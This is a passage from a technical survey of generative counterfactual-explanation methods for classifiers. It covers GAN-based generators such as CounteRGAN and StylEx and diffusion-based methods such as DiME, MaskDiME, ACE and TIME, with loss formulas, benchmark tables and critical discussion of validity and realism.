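Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, give the design in a general form. The generator G receives an input x and a target class y′ and returns the counterfactual x′ = G(x, y′), or else a change to add to x. Its loss, averaged over the training inputs, is

$$L_G = w_f\, \ell\big(f(x'), y'\big) + w_d \lVert x - x' \rVert_1 + w_D \log\big(1 - D(x', y')\big)$$

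The first term enforces validity through the classifier f, and the second enforces proximity. In the third, D(x′, y′) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x′ is a real input of class y′, so the term falls as the counterfactual becomes more plausible. The discriminator has a loss of its own:

$$L_D = -\log D\big(x, f(x)\big) - \log\big(1 - D(x', y')\big)$$

Each training step works as follows:

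1. Take a batch of real inputs, label them with the classifier, and choose a target class for each.
2. Run the generator to get a counterfactual for each input.
3. Update the discriminator so that it rates the real inputs higher and the counterfactuals lower.
4. Update the generator to reduce L_G, passing the gradient back through the classifier and the discriminator.

The classifier's own weights never change. Its predictions also serve as the labels, so the method needs no true labels.

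In the loan example, only one of the three terms, the distance term, penalizes a useless generator that turns every refused applicant (a, b) into (−a, −b). The score changes sign, so the bank would approve every output. The data are symmetric around the average customer, so the outputs have exactly the same distribution as real approved applicants, and no discriminator could tell them apart. But the poorest applicants become the richest, and the applicant at (−1, −1) moves to (1, 1), which is twice as far away as the average customer.

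The discriminator also pushes counterfactuals further past the boundary than any single applicant needs. Real approved applicants have an average score of 0.94, so if the generator gave everyone a score just above 0, the discriminator would soon learn the pattern, even though such a score is ordinary for any one customer.

For images, Van Looveren and colleagues add a cycle-consistency term, which penalises the generator if it cannot turn the counterfactual back into the original. This discourages changes that discard information about the original input, but it does not ensure that the change is small. For instance, applying the reflection in the loan example twice restores every applicant exactly, however far it moves them the first time.

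### Keeping the classifier in the loss

A GAN can also translate one class into another without using a classifier. Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023) deliberately omit the classifier in *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, arguing that it may rely on only a few signs of a disease, while a diagnosis should take account of all of them. Their network turns a scan showing disease into a healthy version of the same scan and maps the difference. The result describes the disease as it appears in the data, so it is not a counterfactual explanation of any classifier.

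In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) measured how much the classifier term contributes. The classifier they explained detects pneumonia in chest X-rays with 91.7 per cent accuracy. Their generator is a CycleGAN, which trains one network for each direction between two classes and adds a cycle-consistency term. Including the classifier in the loss raised the share of translated test images that changed class from 37.75 to 94.68 per cent. In a study with 118 participants, these counterfactuals helped people understand the classifier better than two methods that highlight important regions of the image.

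Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) provide evidence in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that such counterfactuals also reflect what the classifier has learned. They added a black dot to most X-rays of patients with pneumonia and to few of the others. They then trained an ordinary classifier, which could use the dot as a shortcut, and a second one with a method designed to prevent shortcuts. They used the same CycleGAN design to explain both. The counterfactuals for the ordinary classifier mainly changed the dot, while those for the second changed the lungs.

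To quantify this, Kumar and colleagues trained a separate network to detect the dot and measured how much its output changed between the original and the counterfactual. The average change was 0.80 for the ordinary classifier and 0.12 for the other. The usual measures of proximity and change in the classifier's output were similar for both classifiers, so they would not have revealed the shortcut.

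### CounteRGAN learns only the change

Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2020), in *CounteRGAN*, train a generator that outputs only the change to the input, which they call a residual. The counterfactual is x + G(x). With f_t as the classifier's score for the target class t, the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log D(x) + \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big) + \log\big(1 - f_t(x + G(x))\big) + \alpha \lVert G(x) \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert G(x) \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

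Without the third term, the generator could output zero, since the original inputs already look real. The last two terms keep the change sparse and small. The generator takes no target class as input, so each target class needs a separate generator.

The residual is meant to prevent mode collapse. In the loan example, a collapsed generator would output the same ideal customer profile for every refused applicant. A residual generator could still collapse by learning G(x) = c − x, which turns every input into c, but the penalties discourage such large changes.

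Nemirovsky and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, where the target was always the digit 4, on the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset of 768 patients, and on COMPAS, a dataset of 7,214 arrests in Florida. The COMPAS classifier predicts whether a defendant will avoid reoffending within two years. The baselines were a gradient search based on Wachter's method, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, and a plain GAN that was trained with the classifier but outputs a whole new input. They measured realism by the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, where lower is better.

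| Dataset | Method | Gain in target score | Reconstruction error | Size of change | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient search | 0.83 | 4.56 | 21 | 4,130 |
| | Prototypes | 0.43 | 4.58 | 54 | 5,360 |
| | Plain GAN | 0.69 | 4.50 | 152 | 13 |
| | CounteRGAN | 0.80 | 3.95 | 79 | 13 |
| Diabetes | Gradient search | 0.15 | 2.20 | 1.6 | 1,196 |
| | Prototypes | 0.13 | 2.03 | 1.1 | 3,212 |
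| | Plain GAN | 0.15 | 3.33 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| | CounteRGAN | 0.33 | 1.79 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| COMPAS | Gradient search | 0.38 | 1.60 | 2.1 | 1,705 |
| | Prototypes | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 3,312 |
| | Plain GAN | 0.29 | 0.57 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| | CounteRGAN | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

On MNIST, CounteRGAN's images had nearly the same reconstruction error as real test images, which averaged 3.89. The plain GAN collapsed and produced the same image of a 4 for every input. CounteRGAN was also over 300 times as fast as the gradient search, excluding training time.

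The results on tabular data are less convincing. On the diabetes data, Nemirovsky and colleagues generated each counterfactual freely and then restored the original values of features that a patient cannot change, such as age. The patient therefore receives a different record from the one the discriminator judged during training. On COMPAS, CounteRGAN raised the target score by only 0.07 on average, so many defendants far from the threshold probably kept the same prediction, but Nemirovsky and colleagues do not report what share of predictions changed.

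The realism measure is also weak because a generator that keeps returning a few typical records can score better on it than real records do. The plain GAN's COMPAS records had a reconstruction error of 0.57, well below the 0.87 of real defendants.

When the classifier's gradient is unavailable, a variant of CounteRGAN weights each real example in the discriminator's loss by its score f_t(x). Nemirovsky and colleagues prove that, with an ideal discriminator and a flexible enough generator, the outputs converge to the distribution

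$$p(x) \propto f_t(x)\, p_{\text{data}}(x)$$

This does not ensure validity. Suppose half of the records have a target score of 0.9 and half have 0.3. In the weighted distribution, a quarter of the records still come from the low-scoring half, so even a perfectly trained generator would miss the target class a quarter of the time. The proof also leaves out the penalties on the size of the change, which would keep the outputs closer to the originals.

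One COMPAS example shows how hard it can be to interpret these counterfactuals. For a 24-year-old defendant with three prior offences, the gradient search recommended nine fewer, which is impossible. The variant without gradients changed several features, including the defendant's race, which it changed to Caucasian. Nemirovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier is probably biased. That may be right, but the discriminator favours combinations of features that are common in the data, so if race correlates with the other features that changed, the generator may have changed race to keep the record plausible. Changing race alone and rerunning the classifier would separate the two explanations.

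### StylEx finds the attributes behind a decision

A counterfactual that changes many things at once does not show which of them mattered. *Explaining in Style* (2021) addresses this with StylEx, which trains a generator to reproduce images and then searches for single attributes that shift the classifier's decision. StylEx therefore combines an amortised generator with a search.

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that constructs an image layer by layer. A long list of numbers, the style coordinates, controls the features in each layer, and a single coordinate often corresponds to one visible attribute, such as the size of a cat's pupils. An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns without the classifier, so it may have no coordinate for the details on which the classifier relies. StylEx brings the classifier into the training in two ways. An encoder E compresses the image x, and the generator receives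 the result together with the classifier's output C(x). The loss then compares the classifier's output for the original with its output for the reconstruction x′:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + \lVert x' - x \rVert_1 + \mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x') + \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert_1 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[C(x') \,\Vert\, C(x)\big]$$

The first term is the usual GAN loss and the second is a regulariser from StyleGAN2. The next three make the reconstruction resemble the original in its pixels, visual features and encoding. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the classifier gives the same output for both images.

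After training, a procedure called AttFind looks for the coordinates that matter. For a chosen target class, it takes a set of images that the classifier assigns to other classes and proceeds as follows:

1. Move each style coordinate up and down in each image, and record how much the classifier's score for the target class rises.
2. Discard any coordinate that on average raises the score in both directions.
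3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Remove the images for which this one change has a large effect, then repeat with the rest until no images remain or the list is long enough.

To explain a single image, StylEx either shows its most influential attributes one at a time or keeps adding attributes until the class flips.

*Explaining in Style* applies the method to seven classifiers for animals, faces, leaves and retinas, each at least 95 per cent accurate. For six of them, it reports how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the decision across 1,000 images per classifier. It compares the method with AttFind on an ordinary StyleGAN2 and with an earlier method that finds style coordinates by comparing their values between classes.

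| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal swelling from diabetes | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Gender of a face | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces, where an ordinary StyleGAN2 already captured the relevant attributes. It was essential for retinas, where the signs of disease are small and local. Without the classifier terms, the generator drew only healthy retinas, so no coordinate could show the disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes rarely flipped the classifier's decision, but changing forty flipped it for 94 per cent of the images.

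A user study tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute, then picked which of two further animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right half the time. With StylEx they were right in 96 per cent of cases for perceived gender (78 with the earlier method), 98 for perceived age (85), 92 for leaves (91) and 93 for cats and dogs (65).

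Other participants described single attributes of the face and animal classifiers in one to four words. For every StylEx attribute except one, all the descriptions shared a word, and everyone used "glasses" for the top attribute of the perceived-age classifier. This is good evidence that the attributes are clear to people, but the study did not test whether seeing them helps anyone predict the classifier's decisions.

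Researchers have since used StylEx to form hypotheses about medical images. The review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes 2024 work on eye photographs and chest X-rays. It notes that the method cannot establish causes and that social and cultural factors may complicate the results.

### The same design for faces, heartbeats and census records

Van Looveren and colleagues applied their general loss to three kinds of data by changing the networks and keeping most of the loss.

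The face experiments used CelebA photographs in four classes, young or old and smiling or not. The generator was an adapted BigGAN, a large image GAN, with loss weights of 0.5 for validity, 2 for proximity, 2 for cycle consistency and 1 for the discriminator. Its counterfactuals had an FID of 5.76, against 96.56 for BIN, an earlier amortised GAN. BIN tended to paste a similar smile onto every face, while the new generator adapted the smile to the person.

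For time series, they used 5,000 heartbeats from one patient with severe heart failure and a classifier that separates normal beats from abnormal ones. The generator was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. They compared it with the prototype method using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples. Over both classes together, the prototype method's counterfactuals were closer to real heartbeats (0.027 against 0.035). Within each class, the generator's were closer (0.096 and 0.15, against 0.22 and 0.21). The prototype method had changed the heartbeats just enough to flip the classifier, so they still looked like their original class, which measuring plausibility over all the data would not have shown.

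For tabular data, they used the *Adult* dataset and adapted CTGAN, a GAN for mixed numerical and categorical features. They dropped the cycle term and raised the proximity weight to 10. The generated records were closer to real ones than those from DiCE or the prototype method, both overall and within each class. The generator also made the smallest numerical changes, but it changed 2.1 categorical features on average, compared with 0.4 for DiCE.

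Some individual records still contain artifacts from the generator, such as a capital gain of −2 or −5 dollars. Others change the working week from 40 hours to 39, whether the record moves to the high-income or the low-income class. This is probably noise from the generator, much like the reconstruction error of a VAE. Van Looveren and colleagues report no flip rate alongside these comparisons.

### Unstable training and lost identity

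GAN training is unstable because each network's task changes whenever the other improves. A discriminator that becomes too accurate can also stop the generator from learning. If the discriminator's output D is a sigmoid of u, the derivative of the generator's loss term log(1 − D) with respect to u is −D. When the discriminator assigns every counterfactual a near-zero probability of being real, D is close to zero, and so is the gradient that the generator receives from this term.

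Several remedies exist, but they take work. Van Looveren and colleagues had to add a penalty on the weights of BIN's discriminator before its generator received a useful signal. They also saved the model after each pass through the data and kept the version with the most realistic-looking counterfactuals, so somebody has to watch the training and judge the results.

A generator may also learn to replace a person instead of changing one attribute. A photograph of a different smiling person would satisfy both the classifier and the discriminator. Zia and colleagues describe an earlier method with this fault. It could turn a diseased scan into any normal-looking scan, so the differences included anatomy unrelated to the disease. Cycle consistency and proximity penalties reduce the problem. Researchers often check the result with pixel differences or structural similarity, but neither directly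 measures whether a face still belongs to the same person.

Methods that handle each pair of classes separately need even more training. C3LT, a GAN method that does no search at run time, learns two transformations for every pair, so ten classes require 45 sets of models. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) compared it with a single flow-matching model, which learns to move images gradually from one class to another. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, C3LT reached the target class for 99 per cent of images and CounterFlow for all of them. C3LT also had a worse FID (115 against 63) and used 481 million parameters to CounterFlow's 39 million. Diffusion models and their relatives have largely replaced GANs for generating images.

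### Counterfactuals that miss the target class

A search tests each candidate with the classifier and usually stops only when the class has flipped. An amortised generator returns its output whether or not the class has flipped, because the classifier term in its loss encourages flips on average but does not guarantee one for each image. Mertes and colleagues' generator flipped 99.77 per cent of the normal X-rays but only 87.19 per cent of those showing pneumonia, so about one in eight explanations for the pneumonia X-rays did not change the class.

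One more call to the classifier would detect such a failure but not repair it. Running the generator again gives the same output, unless it also takes random noise as input. A system that must always give an explanation therefore needs a search to fall back on.

The problem is worse when the loss includes only an imitation of the model being explained. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) explains agents that play the Atari games *Pacman* and *Space Invaders*. An agent chooses an action for each state of the game, so it is in effect a classifier whose classes are actions. The method uses StarGAN, in which a single generator handles all classes and the discriminator has a second output that predicts the class. The agent is used only to label the training images. The discriminator learns to predict those labels, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator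 classifies as real and as the requested action.

This approach works without access to the agent's gradients, but only 46 to 70 per cent of the counterfactuals made the agent choose the requested action, compared with 17 to 28 per cent for an earlier method. For one *Pacman* agent, the rate fell from 59 to 45 per cent when Huber and colleagues trained the generator on data prepared without removing duplicate states, balancing the actions or adding random moves to vary the games.

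Even so, the counterfactuals helped participants identify what mattered most in the behaviour of three *Pacman* agents. Participants scored 1.65 out of 3 with counterfactuals and 0.80 without them. The counterfactuals did not help them choose which agent to use for a task, and some participants complained about visual artefacts.

Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026) point out in *AVCG* that counterfactuals made for one fixed classifier often become invalid when it is retrained. They instead train their amortised generator against a distribution of plausible classifiers, and find that the validity of its counterfactuals stays high when the classifier changes. *DiCoFlex* (2025) generates several different counterfactuals for tabular data in one pass and lets the user change the constraints without retraining the generator.

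### A generator against three searches

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared an amortised GAN with methods that train no generator. The task, CitiBikes, simulates a bike-sharing system with five stations. An agent sees 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station and the weather, and decides how many bikes to move and between which stations. Gajcin and colleagues selected 100 states in which the choice of action mattered most and looked for similar states in which the agent would act differently.

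They adapted GANterfactual-RL from images to tables and trained it on 500,000 samples. The other three methods are versions of RACCER, which searches for counterfactuals by running the simulator. It looks for states that the agent could reach in few steps, with high certainty, and through actions it would be likely to take. The basic version uses a tree search. RACCER-Advance uses an evolutionary algorithm to explore possible futures, and RACCER-Rewind uses one to explore alternative pasts.

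| Method | Training beforehand | Seconds per explanation | Plausible | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | about 16 hours | 0.00073 | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER (tree search) | none | 191 | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 | 100% | 59% |

All four methods found a counterfactual for 99 per cent of the states. This was an easier test than the Atari one, because any action different from the original counted. The generator was by far the fastest once trained, so whether it is worth training depends on how many explanations the operator needs. A user waiting for a single explanation might find even 35 seconds too long.

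A counterfactual counted as plausible if it satisfied three rules, for example that no station holds more bikes than its capacity. The searches move only through states that the simulator can produce, so they could hardly break these rules, and their perfect score does not show that the states they found are common. The generator had to learn the rules from the dataset, and it broke at least one in 18 per cent of cases. Checking its outputs against the rules would remove these failures, but the states they were meant to explain would then have no explanation.

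The searches still need a model of the world, in this case a simulator that someone has to write and maintain. Gajcin and colleagues also had to modify the simulator so that a search could restart from any intermediate state. A bank has no comparable simulator of its applicants' lives, so this way of producing realistic counterfactuals is practical mainly where the rules of the system are known.

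## Diffusion models and borrowed pretrained generators

Diffusion models have replaced GANs largely because they train more stably and usually produce better images. A diffusion model must run its network many times to produce one image, so each explanation is slow. But the network usually learns what images look like without using the classifier, so one diffusion model can help explain many classifiers, and a user may be able to download a pretrained model instead of training one.

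### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model works with a fixed series of noise levels, numbered from 1 to T. At level t, the noisy version of an image x is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here ε is noise from a standard normal distribution, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. To produce a counterfactual, a typical method proceeds as follows:

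1. Add noise to the original image up to a chosen level τ, for example 60 out of 200. This hides the fine detail but keeps the layout.
2. Run the network to estimate the mean μ_θ(z_t) and variance Σ_θ(z_t) of the slightly cleaner image at the next level down.
3. Compute the gradient of a loss L that falls as the classifier's score for the target class rises, and shift the mean against this gradient.
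4. Draw the next image from a normal distribution with the shifted mean, and repeat until no noise is left.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to drawing

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(z_t) - \Sigma_\theta(z_t)\, \nabla_{z_t} L,\; \Sigma_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

The guidance follows from the same Bayes' rule that Schut and colleagues used to describe a plausible counterfactual. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the product into a sum:

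$$\nabla \log p(z_t \mid y') = \nabla \log p(z_t) + \nabla \log p(y' \mid z_t)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term and the classifier supplies the second. But the classifier learned from clean images, so its output for a noisy one may be unreliable. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building a classifier into the diffusion model. This classifier uses named concepts that the user can switch on or off. The counterfactuals explain the built-in classifier, so they don't help a hospital understand the one it already uses. Most other methods keep the existing classifier and give it a clean image estimated from the noisy one.

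### DiME's nested denoising

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced the first of these methods, DiME. After each guided step, DiME runs the whole remaining denoising process without guidance and passes the clean result, x_t, to the classifier. The loss for the next step is

$$L = \lambda_c L_{\text{class}}(x_t, y') + \lambda_p L_{\text{perc}}(x_t, x) + \lambda_1 \lVert x_t - x \rVert_1$$

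The first term enforces validity. The other two keep the result close to the original, one by comparing features from a trained network and the other by comparing pixels. DiME fixes λ_p at 30 and λ_1 at 0.05. It tries 8, 10 and 15 for λ_c, stopping when the class flips. To save memory, it treats the noise as a constant instead of passing the gradient back through the nested denoising, so the gradient for the noisy image is the gradient for the clean image divided by √ᾱ_t.

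The nested runs account for most of the network calls. With τ = 60, the first guided step can use the original image as its clean image. The new noisy image then needs 59 calls to become clean, the next one 58, and so on down to zero. That makes 1,770 nested calls, plus 60 for the guided steps. The total of 1,830 agrees with the roughly 1,800 steps that Oueslati and colleagues report. In general the count is τ(τ + 1)/2, so it grows with the square of the number of levels, or on the order of T². An image that needs all three values of λ_c takes 5,490 calls.

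### Estimating the clean image in one step

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, removed the inner loop. Their method, FastDiME, solves the noise equation for the clean image, using the network's own estimate ε_θ of the noise:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

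The same network output also gives the mean for the next guided step. Sixty steps therefore need about 60 network calls, or 120 if the program computes the output twice per step, and the number of calls grows in proportion to T.

The drawback is that the image is blurry, like a VAE's, because the formula estimates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. FastDiME limits the blur with a mask that allows changes only at the pixels where the current estimate differs most from the original.

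*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) bases the mask on the classifier instead. At every step, it computes the gradient of the classification loss for each pixel of the clean estimate and keeps the pixels with the largest values, 5 per cent for smiles and 10 per cent for most other tasks. Outside this mask, it replaces the noisy image with the original plus the appropriate amount of noise. A second, smaller mask inside the first determines which pixels of the clean estimate may differ from the original. Because it recomputes both masks at every step, they can follow a mouth as it changes shape.

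An ablation on CelebA photographs, where the task was to add or remove a smile, shows how much each part contributes. A lower FID means more realistic images.

| Variant | FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| DiME, nested denoising | 3.17 | 97.2% |
| One-step estimate, no mask | 95.76 | 55.2% |
| The same with gradients 8 times as strong | 15.94 | 100% |
| The same with a fixed mask | 4.21 | 99.7% |
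| MaskDiME, with two changing masks | 0.71 | 100% |

The method fails when it uses the one-step estimate alone. The stronger gradients restore validity, and the masks restore realism, partly because they put back most of the original photograph.

### ACE cleans an adversarial example

ACE, introduced in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023), instead starts with an ordinary adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model to clean up the resulting changes to the image. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) describes this cleaning as a filter F_τ, which adds noise to an image up to level τ and then removes it without guidance. The filter largely removes faint adversarial patterns because they look like noise, while larger structures remain.

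At each step of the attack, ACE filters the current image, passes the result to the classifier and sends the gradient back through the denoising to the image. A second stage makes the change local. According to *CoLa-DCE* (2024), it finds the region where the change is most likely to matter, then uses the counterfactual inside that region and the original image outside it.

The loan example shows why the filter has to be part of the attack. For normally distributed data, a filter at the level where ᾱ = 0.5 keeps, on average, 66 per cent of a deviation from the average customer along the line a = b, but only 9 per cent of a deviation against the correlation. Filtering the nearest boundary point, (−0.6, −1.2), after the attack would give about (−0.56, −0.62). The savings would then look normal for the income, but the score would be −0.51, so the bank would refuse the loan.

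When the attack runs through the filter, the gradient changes from (2, −1) to (0.46, 0.19). The search now raises savings along with income, although the classifier's weight on savings is negative. The smallest change that reaches the boundary after filtering gives a cleaned counterfactual of about (−0.07, −0.13), close to the average customer and 1.28 from the applicant. Part of that distance comes from the filter, which pulls every applicant towards the average.

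Sending gradients through a chain of denoising steps takes about ten times as much memory as MaskDiME needs. Weng and colleagues also point out that the class may change back when a method repaints part of the image in a second stage, after the search has finished.

### Speed, realism and flips

Guo and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 CelebA faces with one V100 graphics processor (GPU). MaskDiME ran over 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME. Fewer network calls account for a 15- to 30-fold speedup over DiME. MaskDiME also flips more images with the first value of λ_c, so it restarts less often.

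They measured realism separately, on the full benchmark. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the mean m and covariance C of the features that a trained network computes for real and generated images:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2\,(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated. MaskDiME scored 0.71 and DiME 3.17. However, a set of unchanged photographs would score 0, and invisible adversarial examples would do almost as well, so methods that leave most of the image unchanged have an advantage. A split version reduces this advantage by comparing counterfactuals made from one half of the photographs with the photographs in the other half.

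The next table gives both versions for smiles, along with results for sorrel horses and zebras, two classes from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. RCSB is a diffusion method that restricts changes to a region selected beforehand. The ACE results are for the version that penalises absolute pixel differences.

| Method | Smile: FID | Smile: split FID | Smile: flip rate | Sorrel–zebra: FID | Sorrel–zebra: flip rate |
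|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 4.89 | 97.2% | 222.9 | 0% |
| FastDiME | 4.18 | 6.13 | 99.0% | 96.5 | 14.0% |
| ACE | 1.27 | 3.97 | 97.6% | 84.5 | 47.0% |
| RCSB | 2.98 | 4.79 | 99.8% | 8.0 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 0.71 | 3.29 | 100% | 32.5 | 99.7% |

DiME's FID for smiles is 4.5 times MaskDiME's, but its split FID is only 1.5 times as high. Even two halves of the real photographs would have a split FID above 0, which lowers the second ratio somewhat. Still, much of MaskDiME's lead in the first column probably comes from pixels it left unchanged.

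DiME's flip rate on sorrels and zebras is 0 per cent, and its FID shows that the images were badly damaged. These figures come from the RCSB paper, which used DiME as a baseline, so better settings might have improved some of the images. However, FastDiME fails in a similar way, and turning a horse into a zebra changes the whole animal, while adding a smile changes a few hundred pixels. RCSB's images are the most realistic on this task by a wide margin. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's gradients are noisy on ImageNet, which makes MaskDiME's masks less accurate.

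A high flip rate does not rule out adversarial changes either. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* applied its surrogate test to a hair-colour classifier trained on faces in which hair colour almost always matched gender. The share of counterfactuals that flipped both the classifier and the surrogate was 19.5 per cent for DiME, 25 per cent for ACE, 8.4 per cent for FastDiME and 96.5 per cent for SCE, a slower diffusion method. SCE follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which probably helps it in a test that uses another copy. But the low scores of the other three suggest that denoising removes less of the adversarial pattern than one would expect from their images. The test did not include MaskDiME.

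Methods also differ in how varied their explanations are. Across five random seeds, DiME's counterfactuals for the same face varied about five times as much as MaskDiME's on a measure of visual distance. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie count this diversity among DiME's strengths, but Guo and colleagues attribute it largely to background changes unrelated to the decision.

### What "training-free" means

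Guo and colleagues call MaskDiME "training-free", and they trained nothing for their experiments. They downloaded classifiers and diffusion models that earlier researchers had trained for the same benchmarks. Each diffusion model had been trained on the kind of image it would edit, such as faces or street scenes. The method is therefore training-free only if a suitable model already exists.

Pretrained diffusion models exist for popular benchmarks but often not for other data. A factory that photographs circuit boards, for example, would probably have to train its own before using MaskDiME, which would then depend on that model just as REVISE depends on its VAE.

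Training-free methods can still need tuning. Guo and colleagues chose the guidance strength separately for each dataset by looking at the results, and settled on values between 6.5 and 14. They also set the mask size by task. This tuning takes far less work than training a diffusion model, but a person has to repeat it for each new kind of image.

### General-purpose image generators

When no generative model is available for a dataset, one option is to use a generator already trained on a wide range of images. Stable Diffusion, a public model trained on images and their captions, produces an image from a written description. To save computation, it runs the diffusion process on the latent codes of an autoencoder and decodes the result at the end.

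In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), Farid, Schrodi and colleagues built LDCE on models of this kind. They first followed the classifier's gradient through the autoencoder's latent space without diffusion, much as REVISE does, and got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. An autoencoder that reproduces nearly every detail of an image can also reproduce an adversarial pattern. Running the diffusion model in the same latent space produced more meaningful changes.

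LDCE also had to deal with unreliable classifier gradients. An earlier method, DVCE, used a second classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) explains that DVCE measures the angle between the two classifiers' gradients and, if it is too large, turns the gradient of the classifier being explained towards that of the robust one. When the gradients differ greatly, the counterfactual depends mainly on the robust classifier rather than the one the user asked about.

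LDCE needs no such classifier because a diffusion model that accepts a description already contains one implicitly. Let ε_θ(z_t, y′) be its noise estimate when the description is the target class, and ε_θ(z_t, ∅) the estimate without a description. The difference between them gives

$$\nabla \log p(y' \mid z_t) = \frac{\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, y')}{\sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

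LDCE compares the classifier's gradient, patch by patch, with the direction that would make the image more like the target class according to the diffusion model. It filters out the patches where the two disagree, so the diffusion model influences which of the classifier's reasons appear in the explanation.

LDCE trains nothing, but it needs the classifier's gradients and a target class that the generator can depict, such as "zebra". A company's own fault code would work only if somebody found a description that produced the right images. With written descriptions, LDCE flipped the classifier's decision on 81 per cent of the sorrel and zebra images, with an FID of 82.4, far worse than MaskDiME's 32.5. On CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of the face dataset, its FID for smiles was 13.6, against 2.5 for MaskDiME.

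Luu and colleagues improve on this with ECED, which selects a small region before editing and discards the gradient elsewhere. It reached an FID of 33.0 and a flip rate of 98 per cent on sorrels and zebras. But it also fine-tunes the autoencoder's decoder for every input to keep the background intact, so the borrowed generator needs some training for each explanation.

TIME, introduced in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023), uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, not its gradients. The classifier labels a set of images, and TIME tunes a text embedding for each class. A text embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the generator, so in effect TIME adds a new word for "whatever this classifier labels a smile". To explain an image, TIME works out which noise would generate it, then runs the generator again from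 that noise with the word for the target class. This solves the problem of unnamed classes, but each set of embeddings works for only one classifier, so the user has to tune new ones for the next.

TIME does fairly well on smiles in CelebA-HQ, flipping the classifier's decision for 97.1 per cent of the images with an FID of 11.0. For age, the flip rate falls to 89.9 per cent. A face-recognition network matched only 79.3 per cent of the age counterfactuals to the person in the original image, compared with 95 per cent for DiME and 100 per cent for MaskDiME.

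Street scenes are harder still. The classifier in this test decides whether a car should drive on or slow down. TIME scored an FID of 51.5 and a flip rate of 81.8 per cent:

| Method | Generator | FID | Flip rate | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | Stable Diffusion | 51.5 | 81.8% | 0.77 |
| DiME | trained on street scenes | 7.9 | 90.5% | 0.95 |
| ACE | trained on street scenes | 1.0 | 99.9% | 1.00 |
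| MaskDiME | trained on street scenes | 3.2 | 100% | 0.99 |

The last column compares the images' features in a separate network, where 1 means no difference. TIME altered the scenes more than any other method and still missed the target class almost one time in five, probably because the decision can depend on something as small as the colour of a traffic light, while TIME regenerates the entire street using a single word. The comparison does not isolate the effect of borrowing a general generator, because the other three methods also differ from TIME in using the classifier's gradients.

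### Language models that rewrite text

For text, a large language model can serve as a general-purpose generator. To explain why a spam filter blocked a message, one can give the language model the message, the filter's decision and the target class, and ask for the smallest rewrite that would get the message through. The filter then checks the rewrite. If the filter blocks it too, the language model receives the failed attempt and tries again.

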